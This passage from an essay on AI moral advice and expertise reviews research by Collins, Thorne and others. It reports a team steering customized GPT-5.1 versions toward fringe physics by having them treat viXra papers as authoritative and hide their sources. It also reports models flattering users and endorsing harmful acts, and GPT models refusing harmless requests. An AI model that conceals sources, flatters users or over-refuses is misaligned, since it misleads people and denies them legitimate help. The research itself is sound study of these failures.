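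Collins allows that later systems might acquire the equivalent of an upbringing. They would have to understand speech and recognize objects at least as well as a physically disabled child does, and an ordinary family would have to raise them. Researchers once tried something similar with the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky, who did not get far with language. Collins thinks the apes probably had the wrong kind of brain and vocal anatomy, and he considers computers more promising. He isn't sure raising a computer in a family would work, but he cannot see how anything else could.

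### Eight grounds for ignoring a paper

Collins has better evidence for his claim that experts rely on knowledge that readers lack. He received the paper that gravitational wave physicists declined to pursue from its author in late 2010. He thought it looked technically accomplished but guessed that specialists would ignore it. *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* describes how he emailed it to a dozen of them with a questionnaire. Ten replied, and none intended to study the paper further. Two had heard of the journal and one had heard of the author.

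Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for the dismissal. The physicists gave seven of them, and Collins inferred the other, about training, from his knowledge of how science works. The table lists each reason next to what an outsider might have found in writing.

| Ground for ignoring the paper | What an outsider might find in writing |
|---|---|
| Training had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere | Very little |
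| The style was subtly wrong | Some clues, from comparing many papers |
| They had never heard of the journal | The journal's website, which shows its special concern with work that orthodox science rejects |
| They had never heard of the author | His list of publications |
| They had never come across this paper or a similar one by him | His earlier papers on related arguments |
| He had little record of accomplishment | The journals he had published in over the past decade |
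| The journal's authors formed a small circle and cited each other | Citation counts, but not how much is too much |
| It was a typical attack on relativity, long past its sell-by date | The lack of such work in leading journals |

Collins and Thorne regard almost all these judgments as tacit, and so unavailable to a model that cannot join the physicists' conversation. The table suggests that they overstate this, because a diligent reader could have found much of the evidence, as some of the physicists did when they looked up the author or the journal on the web.

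An outsider might still not know what the evidence meant. If a gravitational wave physicist has never heard of a journal, that counts against the journal, because she would know of any that mattered to her field. Joan has never heard of any of these journals, so her ignorance is not evidence against them. A model has the opposite problem, since it may have been trained on the fringe journals along with everything else.

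Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach the physicists' verdict from the statistics of what people have written. But they argue that statistics alone would also rule out every radical new idea at the start, when hardly anyone has written about it. Physicists are somewhat open to such ideas, particularly from people they respect. Physicists twice considered unorthodox claims by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, although they ignored another of his papers in 1996.

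Models do better once experts have put their conclusion in writing. Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every one answered no. The parents who blamed the MMR vaccine got this wrong after reading about it, so the models seem to have done better from written sources than they did. Collins and Thorne attribute the models' answers to the now overwhelming written consensus, and add that developers may also have corrected the answer by hand. Their claim is therefore limited to disputes that experts have settled only in conversation or not at all.

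### Judging science from text

Other researchers have found that models can judge a good deal of science from text. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), 15 models and a group of human experts tried to tell real findings from altered ones. On one set of questions, for which GPT-4 had written the false findings, the models did better on average than the experts in every subfield. The models were also more likely to be right when they were more confident. Predicting results requires a sense of what is plausible in a field, and the models had acquired theirs from text, without attending scientific meetings. Deciding whose paper deserves attention is a different task, however.

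*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tests something closer to the reviewer's job. It compared models with three experts in appraising research on microbes and cancer. The models found most of the important points that the experts had collectively identified, but they also wrote much longer answers, which gave them more chances to mention a point.

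Models may also be able to acquire tacit knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models analyzed what experts did and put the underlying know-how into words. Their accounts improved decisions and narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the experts' own explanations did. Collins mostly contrasts talk with practice, whereas these models learned from a record of other people's practice. If a hospice kept detailed notes of what its nurses noticed and did, a model might learn things from the notes that the nurses had never thought to tell Joan.

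*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. His definition concerns the causal structure inside a single system, while Collins is mainly interested in knowledge that a group maintains. A model could therefore have Davies's kind of tacit knowledge without Collins's.

### What Collins himself lacked

Collins and Thorne imagine placing a language model among gravitational wave physicists, where it could learn from their conversation as Collins did over 45 years. They say an apprenticeship in physics as a whole would still be missing "in the LLMs and Collins alike". Collins never had one, so he could not make all the judgments the physicists made.

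This is a significant concession, because few people will ever have as much interactional expertise in a science as Collins. Whether it counts against the sufficiency claim depends on how students learn to judge papers during an apprenticeship. If they learn by solving problems and running experiments, then command of the talk is not enough to judge papers. If they learn mainly from their teachers' conversation, Collins only needed to talk to a wider range of physicists, and the claim survives. Collins and Thorne do not say which they mean. Collins's response to the fringe paper is consistent with both, since he correctly predicted what the physicists would do but could not see much wrong with the paper himself.

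In ethics, the general apprenticeship is an ordinary upbringing. Joan has had one, so among carers she is like a trained physicist who moves to a new specialty. A model that somehow sat in on carers' conversations for years would be more like Collins. The concession therefore weakens the case for models more than the case for human advisers without direct experience.

### Goats after the apocalypse

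Collins and Thorne also wanted to see how models would handle a problem that nobody had written about. They started from the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant tries to win a car hidden in one of three boxes. The other two contain goats. After the contestant picks a box, the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the others to reveal a goat and offers a chance to switch. The original choice has a one in three chance of being right, so the remaining box has a two in three chance, and the contestant should switch.

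In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching, even though the contestant could see the car. About a year later, models were getting this right. Collins and Thorne suspect that the models had absorbed people's discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or that developers had intervened. But when Collins made up a version in which the doors were opaque and the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, ChatGPT handled it perfectly. He and Thorne admit that this puzzles them. It is some evidence against their theory, since probably no one had written about that version before.

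In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne tried another test, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the Monty Hall game. A contestant picks box A, the host opens box C to reveal a goat, and the question is whether the contestant should change boxes. All 20 models on the panel answered yes, and the few answers that mentioned the apocalypse gave it no weight. The ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne used all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no fuel. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two in three chance of containing one. One person wanted to switch to box C, where the goat was already visible.

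Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and discarded four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they argued about the original problem. One of the discarded replies was simply "yes", which was also the models' answer. Even if all 14 are counted, ten people took the goat's value into account and no model did. The 20 models were not fully independent, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Google's Gemini. They may also have treated any mention of the Monty Hall game as a request for the standard solution.

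An adviser could easily make the same mistake. Suppose Peter mentions in passing that his father has started asking what the hospice is like. A model that responds by thoughtfully discussing promises to the dying would miss the most important thing he said.

Collins and Thorne expected models to get the apocalypse puzzle right within a year or two, because their paper would become part of the models' training data. This makes their theory hard to refute, since a model's failure supports it and a later success can be attributed to the paper. A fairer test would use new puzzles for each generation of models and keep the puzzles off the internet until the test was over.

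### Models loaded with fringe physics

Collins and colleagues then showed how easily someone could turn a model into an advocate for fringe science. Two physicists on the team went to viXra, an online archive of work outside the mainstream, and chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine structure constant, a number that measures the strength of electromagnetism. Other members of the team uploaded the papers to two customized versions of GPT-5.1 and instructed the models to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and writing the instructions took a few hours more.

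The physicists asked 11 questions and marked each answer out of ten. The standard model's answers scored from 6 to 10, while the customized models' answers scored from 0 to 2. One question was whether a deeper law of physics could explain the fine structure constant. The physicists answered that nobody knows yet, but a customized model said yes and gave a confident survey of explanations, including the packing of spheres.

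The tests show that a few people can change a model's apparent expertise in a couple of days without affecting its fluency. A company could do the same with moral advice, perhaps by loading its chatbot with pamphlets that say only a bad son uses a hospice, and Peter would have no easy way of knowing. The tests do not show that models cannot tell fringe science from the mainstream, because the standard model mostly could and the team had instructed the customized ones not to try.

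Collins and colleagues add that the non-physicists among them could not have detected the difference without help. Taken literally, that includes Collins, who had twice passed as a gravitational wave physicist. If he could not spot wrong answers to basic questions in that field, passing an imitation game means much less than he has claimed. But the team did not report testing him, and the remark may be careless.

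Collins's expertise looks more useful elsewhere in the same paper. Although he had never practiced physics, he knew enough to devise a test that almost every model failed. He asked a panel of models to write up a discovery by the LIGO detectors of a black hole a thousand times as massive as the sun, with a neutron star of ten solar masses spiraling into it. Only one or two models noticed that neutron stars cannot be that heavy, and none noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a system.

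### Original thought

Collins and Thorne went further and argued that models match PhD students at searching the literature but not at original thought. They wrote that models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question that the written record does not cover.

This is no longer true in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Roughly, the conjecture is that no efficient procedure using only addition and multiplication can compute certain algebraic expressions. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced a version for the proof checker Lean, while researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张,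 2026) cites the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, who thinks the advance goes far beyond earlier techniques, and a researcher at Imperial College London, who says that AI can now do research-level work in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

An earlier proof is an equally poor fit for Collins and Thorne's view that new knowledge starts in experts' conversation and reaches print later. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, describes how Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks trying to understand OpenAI's proof of it. She studied the proof with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, after whom the conjecture is often named, and then explained it in two whiteboard talks. The experts' conversation about the proof came after a model had written it.

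Collins and Thorne allow a role for machines in what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Mathematics resembles it in that fixed rules determine whether a proof is correct. But Collins and Thorne say hypernormal science needs only time and resources, not creativity, and that hardly describes work on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 47 years.

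Their claim about original thought is therefore wrong as stated. A weaker version may still hold for ethics. A model can try many approaches to a proof and keep one that Lean accepts, but no program can check an answer to a moral question, such as whether Peter should break his promise. The model would have to rely on people's reactions, and people may approve of bad advice.

### Newer models

An anonymous referee told Collins that his 2024 paper was already out of date, because a later version of ChatGPT had not invented any books for him. Collins replied that one good answer proved little, and that if developers had solved the problem, he wanted to know how. He compared himself with Dreyfus, whose prediction about computer chess was wrong but helped people understand how the winning machines worked. He admitted that he was not immersed in AI and had no hope of passing an imitation game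 in it.

A scientist may reasonably want an explanation, but someone who needs advice mostly needs to know whether the current model gives good advice. Collins's examples can't establish that, because newer models have replaced the ones that invented his books and overlooked the goats. Researchers would have to repeat those tests before drawing conclusions about today's systems.

His point about private conversation applies to old and new models alike, because better training cannot recover what nobody recorded. The point matters less in ethics than in laboratory science, since people have been writing about their moral lives for thousands of years, but they may leave out what they are most ashamed of. A carer who once gave her mother an extra dose to get some sleep might tell another carer but never write it down. If Peter is tempted to do the same, a friend who has heard that story may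 know to ask him about it.

The problem of control could get worse as models improve, because a more persuasive adviser can do more harm if someone has tampered with it. Collins and Thorne expect models to learn from speech soon, which would give them some of the conversation they now lack. They think this would be dangerous without the boundaries that scientists maintain around their own groups, because developers could not control or correct so much new material.

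## Experiments on AI moral advice

Researchers have tested AI moral advice in three main ways. Some studies ask people to rate the advice, some check whether a model identifies what matters in a situation, and a few measure how the advice affects the recipient. Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so a failure found in 2024 or 2025 may no longer occur.

### How people rate the advice

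The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no significant difference in nuance. In another part of the study, 501 US adults rated the older GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations of moral judgments slightly higher than those written by ordinary Americans.

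Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran a more careful comparison using GPT-4, a 2023 model, and 20 dilemmas from the same column. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that raters would not simply be choosing between two styles. They also used only dilemmas published after the model's release. They warn that Dillion and colleagues' dilemmas may overlap with GPT-4o's training data.

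The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 ethics scholars and clergy, none of whom knew who had written each reply. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 0.48). When raters had to choose between the two, they chose GPT-4's reply 57% of the time. The scholars and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison.

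People were warier of AI advice when they knew its source. In a second experiment with 642 participants, those who had not yet seen any advice chose a human adviser 72.6% of the time. Those who saw both replies chose the human 53.2% of the time when the replies were labeled and 46.3% of the time when they were not.

These comparisons resemble an imitation game, because judges read anonymous answers from an experienced adviser and from a possible pretender. But the judges cannot ask questions, and they are looking for the better answer rather than the genuine one. An answer can be rated better without passing as genuine. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people. The raters judged the model's answers more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent, yet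 they could tell which ones it had written. The human answers came from undergraduates, so they were easy to outdo. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to the study, attributes the high ratings to style.

Ratings also share the main limit of imitation games, since they measure how advice reads, not what happens when someone follows it. Suppose GPT-4 and a former carer both wrote to Peter about his promise. Raters might prefer the model's letter because it was warmer and better organized, even if the carer's plainer letter led to a better final month for his father.

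Expert raters reduce this problem but do not remove it. In the Scientific American article *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that people reading quickly might reject an answer Appiah had thought about at length. Terwiesch, whose study favored the model, said in the same article that good advice is hard to separate from persuasive delivery.

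Terwiesch has also asked how a computer "that has never been alive" can relate to human struggle, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Moral experience may add little to a written reply, or it may add something that raters cannot see on the page. An experimenter could find out by randomly sending each person who writes to an advice column one of the two replies, then asking six months later what they did and how it went. If the replies that raters preferred also turned out better, ratings would be a reasonable substitute for the follow-up; otherwise, Peter could learn little from a high rating.

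Research by Maier and others already gives some reason for doubt. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that AI models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a stronger tendency to prefer doing nothing over acting. The models also had a bias between answering yes and no, which people did not show. Omission bias would matter to Peter if leaving things as they were meant another month without sleep.

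Missing experience might explain part of the omission bias, since someone who has seen the harm of waiting too long may be quicker to recommend a change. It is a poor explanation for the other bias, which depends on how the question is worded, because people don't need moral experience to see that "Should I keep the promise?" and "Should I break it?" are the same question. The way developers train models to be chatbots is a more likely cause, and they could check by testing the same model before and after that training.

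### Problems with the moral features pointed out

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. Almost all of them used cases with what it terms moral packaging, meaning that someone had already selected the facts that matter and left out the rest, as the writer of a letter to an advice columnist does. All but one of the papers tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with some standard answer. Only 23 tested moral sensitivity, the ability to identify which facts of a case are morally relevant. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

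A test is too easy for an adviser when the experimenter has already picked out the relevant facts. If an experimenter writes that Peter promised his father never to use a hospice and can no longer measure the morphine safely, the model only has to weigh those two facts. In real life, Peter might talk for half an hour about his employer, the neighbor's dog and taxi prices without mentioning that last night's entry is missing from the morphine chart.

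Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared the two kinds of problem. In their first experiment, six models and members of the public analyzed 12 published moral cases. They listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of analyses without knowing who had written them.

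The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases. The researchers removed morally loaded words that might give away the answer and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. They also added analyses by professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the pairs.

Kilov and colleagues analyzed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength β. The probability that contestant *i* beats contestant *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(β*i* − β*j*)). With the public's strength set at zero, a model with β = 0.33 should win about 58% of its comparisons with the public. The table shows the significant results for identifying relevant features as expected win rates against the public.

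| Who identified the features | Chance of beating the public, published cases | Chance of beating the public, new cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
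| Philosophers | Not included | No significant difference |

The reversal is real but modest, and the second set of cases differed from the first in more than one way. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, so the models could have done worse on the new cases because they were unfamiliar. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each case but used only each model's first answer. This put the models at a disadvantage in both experiments, so it does not explain why they fell behind only in the second.

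The philosophers did no better than the public on any part of the task. If fluency in moral theory helped people notice what matters, the philosophers should have had an advantage. But judges drawn from the public may not have recognized a better analysis, and the comparison included only nine philosophers' answers.

### Newer models and irrelevant detail

In July 2026 much of the same team published a larger test with a more favorable result. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave 1,000 short cases to eight models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, first in a clean version and then in versions that added short emotional stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation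 as distractions.

The researchers reasoned that a model with moral sensitivity should list much the same features each time. To compare two lists without a human or AI judge, they used a program that turns a text into a vector, a long series of numbers that reflects its meaning. They measured the similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them, *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They matched each feature with the most similar feature in the other list and averaged the cosines of these pairs.

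Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for a model's answers to two unrelated cases. The researchers also included a very small, weak model as a check, and it sometimes scored no better on the distracting versions than on unrelated cases. Distractions often changed how many features the eight main models listed, but the researchers think this mostly reflected how finely the models divided up the same content.

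A model could still make a serious mistake and have a high average. Suppose it lists ten features of Peter's situation in the clean version, including the morphine chart, but omits the chart in the other version. If the other nine features match at 0.9 and the chart's nearest match scores 0.6, the average is 0.87, which is higher than any of the eight models' averages. The researchers acknowledge that a model could also score well by producing the same generic list every time. They had no human answers for comparison.

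The cases may also have been easier, because the researchers favored those with the clearest moral vocabulary, whereas the earlier study removed such words. Irrelevant detail is easier to ignore when the important sentence contains a word like "betrayed" than when the important detail is a blank space on a morphine chart.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used emotional stories and pictures as distractions and reached a more pessimistic conclusion about models' moral judgments. Kilov and colleagues borrowed the stories for their own test. The findings may be compatible, because a model could list the same considerations after reading a sad story and still weigh them differently. A consistent list would do little to reassure Peter if the model's recommendation changed.

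Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both of Kilov's studies, is more confident. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar (2026) writes that moral sensitivity in short written cases "basically seems solved", though he allows that the test may not have been hard enough. He also says that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying relevant features. His group's published results do not quite support this, because the larger study included no humans, and in the only experiment with philosophers, no model did significantly better than the public at this task.

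Lazar agrees that anyone who has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already noticed most of what matters in it. His group has begun testing models on 190 first-person video clips, but it has no human results for comparison, and he makes no definite claim about how well the models do.

### Would a former carer have noticed more?

Learning to notice what nobody has described is one of the five ways moral experience might help. If a lack of experience caused the poor results on the new cases, later models should have the same trouble, because they have no more experience than earlier ones. The 2026 results suggest that the trouble has at least diminished, which points to training or general ability as the cause. This would be easy to check by testing current models on newly written cases of the harder kind.

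A description with too little detail most likely explains the missing morphine entry. A model that receives only what Peter types cannot see the chart, but its reply could include a question about it. The models in the 12-case study were fairly good at identifying what further information to seek, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did this better than the public even on the harder cases. However, the researchers had instructed the models to do this. A chatbot trained to give a satisfying answer immediately may not include such questions unless someone instructs it to.

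A better experiment would compare current models, former carers, and hospice chaplains who had never been carers, and would hide the gap in the chart from all of them at first. Actors playing Peter would mention the gap only if asked, and some advisers would also get a video of the room. If former carers found the gap more often than equally fluent chaplains, experience would be the best explanation. If the video helped all three groups about equally, the problem would be the description. If models caught up as soon as they were told to ask questions first, that would show they could already find the gap but didn't habitually ask the questions needed to do so.

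### Hard choices that models settle alike

An adviser also has to recognize when a choice is hard. In *Crocodile Tears*, a study from Harvard's Allen Lab, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) gave four models three types of choice that psychologists had already used with people. A taboo trade-off sets a value that people hold sacred against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A routine trade-off involves two ordinary values, such as higher pay and a shorter commute. A tragic trade-off forces someone to sacrifice one of two sacred values, such as workers' safety or environmental protection. Peter's choice between his promise and his father's safe care is tragic in this sense.

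The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90B in April 2025, running each one 15 times. The models rated the difficulty of each choice and marked their decision on a scale between the two options.

| Type of choice | Average difficulty rating | Chose first option | Undecided | Chose second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
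| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

People usually find tragic choices the hardest and divide about evenly between the options. The models rated them about as hard as routine ones but nearly always chose the same way, favoring workers' safety or flood prevention. Hubbard and colleagues compare this to crocodile tears, because the models appear to agonize over a decision they make almost automatically. The researchers worry that users will trust a model for seeming to struggle with a dilemma when its answer was highly predictable.

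The models' agreement could have less troubling explanations. Fifteen runs of one model are more like one person answering 15 times than like 15 people, and one person would probably be consistent. Someone can also find a choice painful and still be sure of the answer. The favored option seems to have come first in both tragic scenarios, and in the routine ones the models chose the first option 26 times and the second three times. Some of the agreement may reflect a preference for the first option, which the researchers could test by reversing the order.

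Uniform answers are still a concern when millions of people consult the same adviser. If Joan leans too far toward safety, she affects Peter and perhaps a few other friends, but a model with the same leaning could push thousands of families toward a hospice when many of them had good reason to continue at home.

GPT-4o rated the choices in the typical human order of difficulty in 13 of its 15 runs, while Claude did so only once. Neither had any moral experience, such as having to make a tragic choice, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference between them. Training can greatly change this kind of behavior. Lazar describes a test of whether models' preferences changed consistently as one option became steadily better or worse. A model without chatbot training scored 10%, and the best trained models scored between 70% and 80%.

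### Advice that flatters

People take moral advice from models. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) showed that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's judgments even though it gave inconsistent answers to the same moral question. The best evidence of harm from such advice concerns sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them too much.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 models told users they had acted well. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases. Models also endorsed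 47% of a wide range of actions, including acts of deception, that the researchers had chosen because they might harm the user or someone else.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which most forum members had blamed the narrator, then read either a flattering AI response or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

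| Effect of flattering advice | Reading about a conflict | Discussing one's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Making amends meant apologizing, trying to put things right or changing one's own behavior. Participants trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. In the final version of the study, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and again find that a single conversation can make people less willing to take responsibility.

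These effects are large for one conversation, but the researchers measured intentions and did not check whether anyone apologized. They also heard only one side of the real conflicts, so some participants who became more confident may have been right.

People gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship, which complicates the rating studies. The raters who preferred GPT-4o to Appiah had less reason to enjoy flattery, because they were judging advice on other people's problems, but the finding shows that highly rated advice doesn't always have good effects.

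A lack of moral experience does not explain the difference between the two groups in these experiments, because neither the flattering chatbot nor the non-flattering one had any. Changing the chatbot's instructions was enough to change the effect. Limited information is also an incomplete explanation. A model gets only the user's side of a quarrel, but the forum members who blamed the post's author had read the same one-sided account.

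An explanation based on incentives fits the evidence better. Developers use people's preferences to train models, and people prefer flattering answers. Cheng and colleagues add that flattery encourages people to return, which gives companies little commercial reason to stop it. The timing of ratings makes this worse, because users usually rate a conversation when it ends, long before they find out whether the advice damaged a relationship.

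The researchers analyzed the conversations and found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If Peter had quarreled with his sister about the hospice, a flattering adviser might tell him that she had no right to interfere, while a better one might ask him what she was afraid of. Joan could learn to ask this from her own quarrels. The chatbot that did not flatter was more likely to bring up the other person even though it had never quarreled with anyone.

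A developer could separate the causes of flattery by training two copies of a model, one on ratings given at the end of each conversation and the other on ratings given three months later, including ratings from the other person involved where possible. If the second copy flattered less, immediate ratings would be at least part of the problem. Giving both copies the other person's account would show how much of the flattery comes from hearing only one side. The experiment should also include human advisers whose pay depends on the same immediate ratings. If experienced advisers began to flatter too, experience would not be much protection against a bad incentive.

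Training can also make a model disagree with users too readily. Lazar describes a study in which his group asked models for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules in cases where helping would do no harm. For example, Peter might ask how to persuade hospital staff to let him stay past visiting hours on what may be his father's last night. GPT models refused such requests at nearly the same high rate as requests they had good reason to refuse. Grok refused few of either kind, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. None of these models has lived through such a situation, so the differences must come from something other than experience. Lazar blames the training that developers use to make models follow rules.

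### Advisers that inspire or command

Even advice that is correct and free of flattery may not be good for the person who takes it. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue that an artificial moral adviser should inspire people to think rather than tell them what to do.

The argument starts from two ways of learning. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she is deferring to him. If he points to the window and she looks, she learns it for herself and doesn't have to rely on his honesty or eyesight.

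Landes and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding deference in ethics. First, someone who defers may know that an act is wrong without understanding why, and so be unable to judge a slightly different case. Second, people have a duty to contribute their own judgment to their community's moral life. Third, virtue takes practice, which people don't get when they defer. Landes and colleagues fear moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make moral decisions, much as drivers who always use satellite navigation lose their sense of direction.

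They therefore prefer what other philosophers have called a Socratic adviser, which questions people and leaves the conclusion to them. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that other scholars similarly want such systems to help people reflect, not to act as arbiters. In Peter's case, this adviser would resemble Archard's philosopher-coach. It might ask what his father was afraid of when he asked for the promise, and whether a hospice would bring that about.

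Helping someone learn seems to require less of an adviser than giving the right answer. Landes and colleagues say that people can learn from a speaker who has no idea what they are talking about. In their example, Rahij makes his usual joke that Sonja has made a mess of her statistics, and she realizes that she really has made a mistake. If they are right, a model could be useful without moral experience or even command of moral discourse.

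Lucky remarks are rare, so an adviser has to choose its questions. Landes and colleagues accept that people must find an adviser's remarks worth considering. When a colleague trained in statistics asks Sonja whether she used the right test, she has good reason to check, but she can laugh off the same question from Rahij. The person who asks Peter about last night's morphine must know enough about caring to suspect a problem. An inspiring adviser needs less authority than a commanding one, but it still has to notice what matters.

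The argument also assumes that the adviser's job is to make people morally better, which Landes and colleagues define mainly as strengthening their motivation to do what they ought to do. Peter is already motivated, but he is exhausted and wants to know what to do by Friday. Searching questions at three in the morning might feel like another burden. A few questions followed by a clear recommendation, with reasons he could reject, might serve him better. This would still involve some deference, but Landes and colleagues' objection is strongest against advice without reasons.

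Researchers could measure whether questions work better than instructions. They could assign people facing a real decision to an adviser that gives a recommendation, one that gives a recommendation with reasons, or one that only asks questions. Some months later, they would ask how each decision had turned out, then present a new problem without any adviser. If Landes and colleagues are right, people who had received only questions should handle the new problem best. Including human advisers with and without experience of the same kind of decision would show whether experience helps someone ask better questions. Questions might also help most people but fail those as tired as Peter.

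## AI systems as ethics reviewers and as judges of other models

Ethics reviewers and model judges work mostly from written material, which language models read quickly and cheaply. The models could still miss a problem that someone with relevant experience would see in the same documents.

### What a reviewer has to decide

According to *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025), a review board's main duties are to check that a study complies with the law, is soundly designed and is ethically acceptable. The board also makes sure that participants will receive enough information and can refuse without pressure. *Understanding health research*, a guide from Britain's Medical Research Council, adds fairness in choosing participants, the burden on them and confidentiality.

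In the carers' study, Joan can settle some of this by comparing the documents with written rules. She can check whether the information sheet includes the carers' right to withdraw at any time, and whether the protocol and the consent form give the same number of interviews.

Other questions need judgment. Joan has to decide whether a ninety-minute interview is too much for someone who sleeps as badly as Peter, and whether he could comfortably refuse if the invitation came from the nurse who brings his father's morphine. She also needs local knowledge. If the hospital's bereavement counselor works only on Tuesdays, a promise to refer distressed carers to her would leave someone interviewed on a Friday waiting four days to see her.

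### Checking documents

Models do well at finding what a document says. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o extract information from Japanese clinical research documents, running each task ten times. Both models described the research design and the risks and benefits correctly every time. GPT-4o got the study's background and objectives fully right in 80% of runs and GPT-4 in 30%, and the other runs were partly right. One mistake was to shorten "trastuzumab BS", the name of a near copy of a cancer drug, to "trastuzumab", the name of the original.

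GPT-4o's answers depended heavily on its instructions. With detailed instructions about where to look and how to answer, it listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten runs. It listed between three and eight when the instructions were ordinary, including compensation for health risks and protection of personal information, neither of which is a reason to join a trial. A single assessor marked the results, and Fukataki and colleagues did not compare them with a committee's findings. The study therefore shows that the model can supply a reviewer with facts, but it does not show that the model can carry out an ethics review itself.

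*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested the next step, comparing a document with a standard. Three models checked the information sheets from six clinical trial applications against the rules of Britain's Health Research Authority, using 32 set queries. Some queries were as simple as whether the sheet explained its abbreviations. Two reviewers who did not know which model had answered rated 77.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses "very good", compared with 56.7% of ChatGPT's and 45.2% of Microsoft Copilot's. Claude also made up the least information and took about seven minutes, while Copilot took 23.

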